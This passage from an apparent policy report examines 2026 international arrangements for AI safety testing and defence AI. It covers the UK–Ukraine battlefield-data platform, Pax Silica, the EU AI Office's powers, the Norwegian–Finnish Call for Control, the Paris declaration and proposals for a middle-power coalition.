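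In return, Britain will "back Ukraine" with its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The government gave no sum of money and named no university, so Ukraine's contribution is much easier to check than Britain's. On the same visit, Burnham announced that the arms company MBDA could release classified information so that Ukraine could assemble SCALP missiles. This was a separate decision, but Ukraine probably judges the data deal as part of that wider support.

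### Who controls the battlefield data

The two leaders agreed to respect each country's sovereignty over its own data, and to protect intellectual property and control exports under national law. Ukraine's cabinet had already adopted Resolution No. 310 on 12 March 2026, according to the law firm Asters, and the defence ministry uses it to decide who may join the platform. A company cannot join if its owners or managers have Russian ties, if it does business in Russia or operates in occupied territory, or if it is under sanctions.

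British companies can train and test their own models in a protected environment, but they cannot open the Ukrainian dataset directly or download it, as reported in LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Each company must first pass Ukrainian export controls. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers in the field. These terms are stricter than Downing Street suggested when it promised British innovators "unparalleled access" and a chance to "plug and play".

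Ukraine had shared battlefield data with allies before, but access to the platform itself is new, as Livingstone (2026) pointed out in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Giving access may suit Ukraine better than sending files abroad, because it can close an account but may not know if someone copies a file.

The protection is limited because a trained model contains much of what was useful in the images and may even have memorised some of them. If a British company takes its model home, Ukraine can't withdraw what the model has learned. The declaration does not settle who owns such a model or whether Ukraine may use it. The companies' licences may do so, but outsiders can't read them.

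AI safety institutes could use the same method for secret test sets. An institute that does not want to share its questions on biological weapons could run a partner's model on its own computers and return only the score.

### Military assurance is not safety evaluation

A low score is reassuring when UK AISI tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but the developers of a military system want a high score because they built it to find and strike targets. Assurance tests whether the system does this reliably and attacks only the right targets, so a drone that is extremely dangerous by design could still pass every test.

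Good assurance for a target-recognition system would start with footage left out of training, preferably from a later month, since both armies change their equipment and camouflage. The testers would add fog, decoys and radio jamming. They would count missed targets and false alarms, and separately measure how often the system mistook civilians for soldiers. British forces would also have to repeat the tests in other surroundings. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* mentions hunting submarines in the North Atlantic, but a model can't learn to recognise submarines from footage of tanks and infantry. Methods for coordinating several drones might transfer more easily.

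The two leaders did not name a body to carry out the joint assurance, or one that could stop an unreliable system. Taskforce RAID, which the government set up in June 2026 with £100 million, leads the British side. It measures success by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated", according to the UK Government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. That goal gives the taskforce good reason to want systems that work, but also a reason to field them quickly. UK AISI appears among its related organisations, but the declaration gives the institute no role. The Norwegian statement at least puts the two kinds of work in separate paragraphs, with different bodies responsible for each.

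### What has happened since the signatures

The Ukrainian partnership has moved faster. Downing Street said in August that pilots with three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, had been "rolled out", although it described the first as still about to begin. That project will use Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. Footsteps and vehicles shake the ground, which slightly changes the light in the cable, and software learns to tell one from the other. The first site is a British base, and the system is meant to protect it from protesters and spies. The second project will explore low-power chips for drones and robots.

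A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Britain was also considering using the data to help commanders make decisions (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

In late September the Ministry of Defence invited British companies to propose AI for drone swarms that keep working when they lose radio contact or satellite navigation. Up to 12 companies can win access to Avengers, and their proposals must meet both countries' needs. The ministry expected to choose the winners within weeks, but neither government seems to have named them by early December. LB.ua reported that more than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models on the platform and that three of the resulting products are in use at the front.

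For Norway, less than a month had passed by then. The closest thing to a result is a plan by the British defence company Arondite to open its first foreign office in Oslo, which LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* mentions. Arondite had just won a £3.1 million contract on a project led through Taskforce RAID, but it must do all of that work in Britain, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Neither report links the new office to the Norwegian statement.

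| Intention | What would show delivery | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting in Norway | A contract that names the user and the capacity | None |
| Contact between UK AISI and AI Norway | A joint test, a shared method or visiting staff | None |
| Defence AI with Norway | A named system on trial with both forces | None |
| British access to Avengers | Names of the companies, then models trained there | Competition open since September; no named winners |
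| Pilots with Ukraine | Test results from the base; a working chip | Two projects described; no results |
| British support for Ukraine | Named universities, sums and Ukrainian recipients | Three British start-ups named; no sums |
| Joint assurance with Ukraine | A common standard and a body that applies it | None |

### One scarce asset or general expertise

A partner can demand more when the other side has fewer alternatives. Britain can't get labelled footage of a current large-scale war from any other friendly country. Ukrainian companies also improve their drones within days of seeing them in combat, and The Next Web's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* describes that experience as the main thing Britain gets from the deal. Ukraine could therefore write the rules for its platform in March, and Britain accepted them in August. Norway is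 in a weaker position because Sweden, Iceland and Canada also have clean power and trustworthy courts.

Although the images are scarce, Ukraine can hardly threaten to withdraw them, because it needs British weapons and money far more urgently than Britain needs the images. This may be why the deal sets such exact terms for the data but is so vague about what Britain gives in return.

Ukraine's advantage will also shrink, because images lose value as armies change their equipment and the supply of new ones will end when the fighting stops. Britain is investing in a possible substitute. In November two state funds joined a $70 million funding round for Agon, a start-up building a "virtual battlefield" for training and testing military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*. Developers still need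 real footage to check whether such simulations resemble a real battle. But the third pillar of the declaration includes research on synthetic data, so Ukraine is helping to develop data that could partly replace its images.

Ukraine can make up for some of this by finding more customers. Other partner countries can also join Avengers, and Ukraine can license the same data to each of them, so Britain's head start may be short. Ukraine also depends on others. Brave1 Dataroom, a sister platform for training military AI, runs on software from the American company Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*.

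Norway's hydropower is less rare than Ukraine's data but will last much longer. Its rivers will still produce power in thirty years, and Norway could charge for the electricity every year. Britain would want to fix the price in a long contract before installing expensive machines there, because moving them later would be costly. Norway's bargaining position would weaken if Britain connected its own data centres to the grid faster.

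A partner with general expertise, such as Singapore, has less bargaining power at first because Britain already has good testers. But its experts can apply their knowledge to each new model and become more useful with practice. A country with one scarce asset gets better terms at the start, but has to use them to secure lasting benefits while it still can. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov expects Ukraine to gain faster progress on autonomous systems, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Ukraine could secure some of that progress by requiring the right to use every model that British companies train on its data.

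## Other partners: South Korea, the United States and the European Union

Countries can also get help with AI safety from partners other than Britain. Canada and South Korea, whose institutes are smaller than UK AISI, have agreed to work with each other. Israel has tied part of its AI research to the United States, where most frontier developers are. Estonia and Ireland belong to the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to models, while UK AISI has to ask for it.

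### Canada and South Korea

The Canadian and South Korean AI safety institutes announced their MoU on 8 July 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) describes the main terms:

- Evaluation: the institutes will exchange methods, tools and evaluations. They will also explore ways to improve testing, from a system's development to its use.
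- Standards: they will support internationally recognised and interoperable guidelines for evaluating frontier models.
- Synthetic content: they will share good practice on the risks of material that AI has generated or heavily altered, such as faked videos.

The announcement mentions no budget and no deadlines like those in Canada's MoU with Australia.

Canada and South Korea each have reasons to work on synthetic content. The Canadian government is researching deepfake detection, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated material. Companies can do this with a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. A Canadian detector will not recognise a Korean image generator's watermark unless the two sides agree on a format or exchange detection tools.

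The Korean and Canadian institutes are also well matched, since neither has power over developers. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who heads the Korean institute, described it "not as a regulator but as a sherpa". Neither can promise the other access to an unreleased model, but they can divide up the work. Suppose each can examine four models a year. If both choose the same four, each model gets a second opinion. If they share only one, they cover seven models and can still compare their methods on the shared one.

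Canada would probably learn more from UK AISI, which has more testers and has seen more unreleased models. But a partner of similar size is more likely to need Canadian help in return, and the arrangement does not depend on whether Britain has access to the latest model. The institutes signed a few weeks after the American export order, but the announcement does not link the two events, and talks had probably begun earlier.

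Both institutes already worked together in the Network, but two can agree on a test faster than ten.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of governments that the United States brought together in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI. These run from minerals through chip factories to data centres, which also need electricity and network cables. The early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Australia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. By June 2026 the group had 24 member countries, including Norway and Finland, according to The National (2026).

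*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Bean of the think tank ORF America, notes that the European Union and Taiwan also take part. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) puts the membership at 35, but this is the number of economies that signed a separate statement at the June summit. Canada is not a member.

Members sign a common declaration, and the United States then makes individual agreements with them based on what each can contribute. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* described this approach as transactional and reported that at least three members had promised funding. Other contributions are in kind. The Philippines has a site for a proposed industrial park, and Panama is the test case for Pax Pass, a project to track and speed up shipments of AI goods. State investors from Singapore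 and the United Arab Emirates may put money into a joint fund, alongside the Japanese company SoftBank.

In return, members hope for American investment and a secure place in the supply chain. Bean found few tangible results so far apart from the Panama pilot and a training initiative with Stanford University, and no clear partnerships with private companies. He still considers Pax Silica the best-placed group to maintain American leadership in technology. Smaller members have to judge for themselves whether they benefit from that American goal.

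### The Israeli declaration of January 2026

Israel, a member of Pax Silica, also has its own agreement with the United States, a strategic partnership on AI, research and other technologies announced on 16 January 2026. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (Governments of the United States and Israel, 2026) sets out plans for joint work on machine learning for health care, cyber security and autonomous systems. The two governments also intend to train specialists together, set up shared research platforms and expand existing research on chips. Israel's research and technology sector is to become a "Pax Silica node".

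The partnership is not legally binding and commits neither government to spending money. The Joint Economic Development Group, an existing body, steers the work.

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, described his country as an asset to the United States because of its innovation and intelligence cooperation, according to JNS's *US, Israel launch strategic partnership on AI in Jerusalem*. The most concrete benefit for Israel would be joint laboratories for applied AI on its own territory, which the head of Israel's national AI agency mentioned in a statement quoted in Steidler's *Israel and America Up Their AI Collaboration*. The joint text mentions only platforms for research, so the United States has not committed to laboratories in Israel.

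The Israeli Prime Minister's Office called Israel the first country to sign a joint AI declaration with the United States, according to Report's *Israel becomes first country to sign joint AI declaration with US* (2026). The claim can only be true of declarations under Pax Silica, because Britain and the United States signed their MoU on AI safety in 2024.

### Does Pax Silica include safety testing?

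The Israeli declaration does not provide for testing the capabilities or safety of AI models. Its passage on protecting sensitive technologies is about keeping research secure. Work on cyber security might produce useful tests, but the governments did not promise any.

None of the wider Pax Silica projects that Bean describes tests models either. The separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* of June 2026, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, is about economic opportunity. Its signatories favour an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

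The closest thing to a safety measure is a proposal from the United Arab Emirates for a platform that would verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Such a system could help to detect a secret data centre, but it would not show whether a model trained in an authorised data centre is dangerous.

Members therefore have to get test results elsewhere, and they can't count on access to American models. When they met in Washington on 25 June, the American export order was still in force.

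### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

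If the Commission doubts that a developer is complying with the Act, it can act in stages under Articles 91 to 93. It first requests documents and information. If these are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

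A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how it uses them.

The powers are also limited, because the Act covers only models that developers put on the European market and does not require the Commission's approval before release. A company can launch a model elsewhere first or keep it out of Europe. UK AISI has often seen models earlier through voluntary access, while ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, waited months for access to Mythos 5.

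### What Estonia and Ireland gain

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has little influence over a developer on its own, but a developer that refused the AI Office could face a fine and lose access to a market of about 450 million people. Estonia does not need to hire its own team to test frontier models. It has a seat on the European AI Board, which the AI Office consults before evaluating a model, and its authorities can call on the EU's panel of scientific experts, possibly for a fee.

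Estonia still has to supervise many of the products that companies build on these models. Suppose a firm in Tallinn sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on an American model. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, an Estonian inspector may need information about the model that the firm does not have. If the inspector can't get it, the Estonian authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

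Ireland benefits differently, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models. Ireland therefore does not have to build a testing body for all of Europe, or decide whether to fine companies that employ many of its people and pay much of its tax. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, the Irish regulator is the lead authority for many of the largest cases in Europe, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

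In exchange, both countries give up control over priorities. The Act does not guarantee a test in Estonian or Irish, and neither government can order the AI Office to examine a particular model. A member state that wants more can still work with Britain directly, as Germany does.

### The EU–UK summit of November 2026

Small EU member states may eventually benefit from British expertise through the EU. EU and British leaders met in Brussels on 20 November 2026, issued the *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (Council of the European Union, 2026) and agreed to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027. According to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, paragraph 54 lists quantum technology, digital wallets, online safety and "artificial intelligence, including AI security and safety" among the areas the partnership "could cover".

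The word "could" means the partnership may not include AI at all. ITPro's *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reported that the leaders had not settled the partnership's structure and wanted to protect their "regulatory autonomy". So Britain is unlikely to adopt the AI Act as part of the deal.

In paragraph 19, the leaders supported Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and a prominent place for AI on its agenda. techUK describes this in one place as support for AI as a topic and in another as support for AI safety, which would be a narrower commitment.

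Britain and the Commission have a modest precedent for working together. In May 2024 the Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, signed an arrangement on enforcing their online platform laws. They planned joint training, expert meetings and studies (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). UK AISI and the AI Office, which already test together in the Network, could cooperate in the same way.

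The European Commission and UK AISI would find it harder to exchange confidential findings than methods and general lessons. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality arrangement. UK AISI is not a regulator, so it might not qualify, and its own terms with developers may be just as restrictive.

### How the options compare

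| Option | Access to models | Legal force | Cost to a smaller country | Freedom to have other partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Britain | No promise of access in the 2026 agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway | Not binding | Mainly staff time | Full |
| Canada–South Korea MoU | None beyond what each institute has | No binding duties announced | Mainly staff time | Full |
| Pax Silica | No promise of access | Not binding | Varies; some members offer money, sites or technology | Formally full |
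| EU AI Office | Right to evaluate models on the EU market | Binding on developers and member states | EU membership and national supervision of AI products | Other agreements possible within EU law |

Only the EU offers a legal right to examine models, and only to its members. A country outside the EU has to rely on voluntary access, whichever partner it chooses.

Most countries combine several arrangements. South Korea belongs to the Network and Pax Silica and has an MoU with Canada. Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica and has agreements on AI safety with Britain and the EU. Canada is outside Pax Silica but has a Digital Partnership with the EU. The partnership's council first met in Montréal in December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Information exchanges like these seldom conflict,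 but each takes up the time of the same few specialists.

Conflicts are more likely over regulation and trade. The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The declaration is not law, so signing it does not weaken the AI Act. But if the AI Office fined an American developer, Washington could complain that Europe was obstructing a partner, and a small member state hoping for American investment might urge the Commission to be lenient.

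Britain could face a similar problem with supply chains. According to techUK, if Britain agrees to cooperate with the EU on a particular supply chain, it would have to achieve results consistent with EU measures. The areas covered include emerging technologies. If the EU and the United States treated the same chip supplier differently, Britain could not satisfy both.

Proposed EU rules on digital sovereignty may also limit what member states can buy. British firms could lose about £20 billion in public contracts under the rules, according to an estimate by techUK, which represents technology companies in Britain, ITPro reported. If the rules pass as proposed, an Estonian ministry could still use British testing methods but might have to choose a European supplier for the AI system itself.

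## The Norwegian and Finnish call for control, and proposals for a middle-power coalition

On 21 September 2026, at the United Nations in New York, Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's President, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. A group of leaders used it to apply political pressure for independent testing of frontier models before release, which most of their countries could not demand by law.

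### What the leaders asked for

Days earlier, on 16 September, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that Støre was in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI. He argued that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

The text, published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is short and contains three demands:

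- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks".
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
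- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The leaders demanded mandatory testing from companies, but a company can drop a rule it has set for itself. Only a law can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass one. They also left "sufficient access" undefined. It could mean an ordinary customer account or, as in UK AISI's cyber tests of OpenAI's models, a version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

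The passage on trusted evaluation offers the most to countries without testers of their own, but the leaders attached no money to it.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors check nuclear material, which is hard to produce and which states must declare under treaties. Inspecting AI models would be harder, because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them. The institution also could not work unless developers gave evaluators access, because it would need test results to know when a model had crossed a threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the call is not binding and sets no thresholds.

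### The first signatories

The Finnish president's list of 21 September has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the Commission. Reports differ on who has joined since, so the table covers only the signatories at launch.

| Region | Countries on the list of 21 September 2026 |
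|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Other European countries and Türkiye | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain, Türkiye |
| Asia-Pacific, Central Asia and North America | Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Africa and the Gulf | Bahrain, Kenya, South Africa, United Arab Emirates |

Eight of these countries belong to the EU, where the AI Office can already demand access to models on the European market. They were mainly asking for similar oversight elsewhere. Of the Network's members, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU supported the call. France, Japan and South Korea did not, and neither did Britain or the United States, the two governments that had tested the most unreleased models.

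The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call and the idea of an institution, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. He also welcomed a brief by the UN's new scientific panel on AI about the loss of human control, and encouraged experts from AI safety institutes to work with the panel. Working with it would give small institutes a way to take part before any new body exists.

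*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a German-language report by cash.ch, carried the sharpest criticism. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, said that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and laws against hacking. His argument is strong for the EU but is of little use to Kenya or Norway, which can't enforce either set of laws against an American developer.

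When an interviewer questioned what an appeal would change, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded the point. He said that Norway nevertheless had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries do the leading research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

### The absence of the United States, China and Britain

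The signatories did not explain in the call why these three countries were missing. The American absence fits President Trump's position, which he wrote in September, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China had proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, which may have made it less interested in an institution designed by others.

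Britain's absence is more surprising, because its government wants much of what the call demands. In his own speech to the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to leading work on a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). He may have wanted to save the subject for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington over mandatory testing while British access to American models was in doubt. Neither explanation has been officially confirmed.

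### Britain's G20 plan

Burnham set out his alternative before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, built on four "guardrails" listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
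3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

UK AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, though he did not say which countries could use it or how many staff would be available. The offer matters to small states because most of them are not in the G20. Norway, Finland, Singapore and Kenya are not members, and of the call's 20 countries, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye are.

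The G20's advantage is that the United States and China both belong to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but needs both powers' support. The G20 works by consensus, however, so either can weaken the text or block it. A compact that Trump would sign might require less than the Norwegian and Finnish call proposes.

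Time is another problem. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. At the pace of 2026, developers will have released several more generations of models by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

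### The Paris declaration of November 2026

The clearest follow-up to the call so far came from France, which had not signed it. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the Norwegian and Finnish call as part of its groundwork.

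The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The version published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI appear on both lists. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but did not sign, and Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

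The language on testing became softer in Paris, where developers were among the signatories. The call demanded mandatory tests before release, whereas the developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise without giving access to any new evaluator.

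Other parts go further than the call. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which covers the months when a company may use a powerful model before outsiders can test it. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. They gave the Network a role in making results comparable and accessible to more countries. A small country could use the repository at almost no cost.

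| | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 | Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with sufficient access | Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| Incidents | Shared reporting between governments | Common classification and timely sharing, including by companies | Quick reporting by developers |
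| International institution | To be explored | Not proposed | Not among the four guardrails |
| Developers' support | None on the launch list | Includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Not yet sought in a final text |

The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris declaration had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it contained no shared limits on risk. The French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange but stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. A coalition that includes Japan may therefore agree on how to test models without agreeing on whether testing should be compulsory.

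Australia has come closest to acting on the call's first demand at home. Seven weeks after signing the call, Albanese announced the planned regulator that companies would have to open their models to.

### Designs for a middle-power coalition

Canada had convened like-minded ministers on AI on 18 September, three days before the launch in New York. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said at Chatham House that like-minded countries should form coalitions to build and govern secure, democratic technology.

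Chatham House saw the Norwegian and Finnish call as a possible start to a middle-power coalition. It described all the signatories as arguably middle powers, and noted that they included democracies such as Australia and non-democracies such as the United Arab Emirates. Under its proposal, Britain would coordinate the group and lead on AI security. The main asset would be shared testing, since UK AISI's annual budget is about eight times its American counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Better tests would give members common evidence about a model, which they could use in their own rules and negotiations.

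One objection to the call is that a joint statement changes nothing by itself. Chatham House conceded that it was "just a call to action", but said it might be a sign that middle powers are creating the tools and networks they need to coordinate. The Paris declaration gives this view some support, since it built on the call and two of the most important American developers signed it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes stronger pressure through trade. Its mechanism is an earlier model for a middle-power coalition, although it is open to all states. An international organisation would certify countries whose oversight of AI met common standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI developed in uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries. A developer would want its government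 to qualify, because otherwise its customers could not sell goods made with its AI to members.

That would be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't see whether a company used a particular model to design a car. Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or products, much as international aviation bodies audit national regulators. This would require fewer inspections, but it would not show where the AI used in a product came from.

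*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious coalition of middle powers that would stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building AI far more capable than humans. Members would restrict such work at home and accept verification, then use trade restrictions and other collective pressure on countries that continued it. The pressure would grow as more countries joined, until the superpowers preferred to join too.

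The United States and China could retaliate long before the coalition was large enough to resist. The design relies on growth to overcome this weakness, but the first members would face the greatest risk and have the fewest allies. A small exporting country that depends on American security guarantees has good reason to wait for others to join first.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a different source of bargaining power for middle powers, which is to build an advanced model of their own. Countries with significant strengths in AI but without American or Chinese scale would pool their talent, computing power, energy and money. They could then refuse an American developer's terms and still have advanced AI. The project would be expensive, since American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, but the countries would share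 the cost, and their model could be a useful alternative without being the best in the world. It would also add another developer to the race, and its owners would have to submit to the same tests they demand of others.

| Design | Members | Source of leverage | Steps towards influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House | Middle powers, with Britain coordinating | Shared expertise in AI security | Coordinate, build common tools, press for safer AI |
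| Trager and colleagues | Any certified state | Markets and chip exports | Set standards, certify countries, restrict trade with the rest |
| Amadori and colleagues | Middle powers first, superpowers later | Trade and collective deterrence | Accept limits, verify them, raise pressure on outsiders |
| *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* | Countries with strengths in AI but limited scale | Pooled talent, computing power and energy | Build a joint model, then bargain with an alternative |

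### If a developer withholds its model

Access to a market is enough to influence a developer when leaving would cost it more than complying. Suppose a company makes $8 billion a year in profit from the coalition's members, and meeting their testing rules would cost it $3 billion in delays and extra work. The company would complain, but it would stay in the market and follow the rules.

If each of 20 members demanded its own test, at $0.5 billion each, the total cost would be $10 billion and the company would leave, even though the members were united. If they all accepted one joint test, each new member would increase the profit at stake and add almost nothing to the cost. The members therefore cannot use their market power without the Network's work on comparable methods.

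In past disputes with regulators, AI companies have sometimes complied and sometimes withheld their products. When Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in spring 2023, OpenAI added privacy information and age checks and returned within about a month. The changes were cheap and the company wanted the users. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a new model that could handle images from the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Meta gave its models away, so it had less revenue to lose in the short term.

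If a developer left, a coalition's companies and hospitals would lose the best tools, at least until open-weight models caught up, and its cyber defenders might face attackers with a stronger model than theirs. Testing rules protect a coalition better if the developer stays and fixes the problems testers find.

The size of a coalition's market does not help it obtain a model if the developer's own government forbids the sale. While the American export order of June 2026 was in force, Anthropic could not have supplied Mythos 5 to a coalition on any terms.

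Chip supply chains seem to offer stronger leverage, because the Netherlands signed the call and is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. But the machines contain American technology, which gives Washington influence over their sale. A Dutch export ban would also hurt the country's most valuable company and would take time to affect the supply of chips, while the models that worry governments run on chips already in use. Energy also gives limited leverage, because a developer can build its next data centre in another country. Talent is even harder to use as leverage, because governments can't easily stop researchers from moving to better-paid jobs in California.

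The coalition is more likely to succeed where its demands suit the developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators in principles for AI legislation that he published in November, according to IBTimes UK. A company that already pays for careful testing gains if its competitors have to do the same. A coalition therefore has some influence over how testing works, but little over a developer that rejects testing.

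### If a member accepts separate terms

In the invented example, the coalition can fail long before all its members leave. If members that account for $6 billion of the profit accept weaker terms, only $2 billion still depends on the joint rules. The developer would rather lose that than pay $3 billion to comply. A few members with large markets can therefore decide the outcome for everyone else, and a developer or the American government would naturally approach them first.

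Canada gave way to this kind of pressure in June 2025, when it dropped a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks. Many signatories of the call also have separate ties they would not want to risk, such as Singapore's investment in Anthropic or Norway's place in Pax Silica.

The EU reduces the problem by giving the Commission exclusive power over developers of general-purpose models, so Estonia can't offer a developer an easier test than Germany. No government has proposed giving the call's signatories such power. A looser group could agree on a minimum that every separate deal must meet, such as one joint test before release and the right to share its results with all members. A member could still negotiate extra benefits for itself, but not by giving up other members' access.

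## What a smaller partner pays, contributes and gains

One joint test costs a developer less than twenty separate ones, but somebody has to pay the people who write and run it. Britain has far more money for this than Canada or Australia. A smaller partner has to decide how much to spend on work that Britain might do anyway.

### Budgets and staff

A dash marks a missing figure.

| Institute | Budget | Date of figure | Staff |
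|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | November 2025 | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams |
| Canada | CA$50 million over five years | November 2024 | – |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in 2025–26 | 2026 | –; still recruiting in 2026 |
| Singapore | S$50 million grant to the host centre, partly for other work | October 2022 | – |
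| South Korea | – | – | – |
| Japan | – | – | – |

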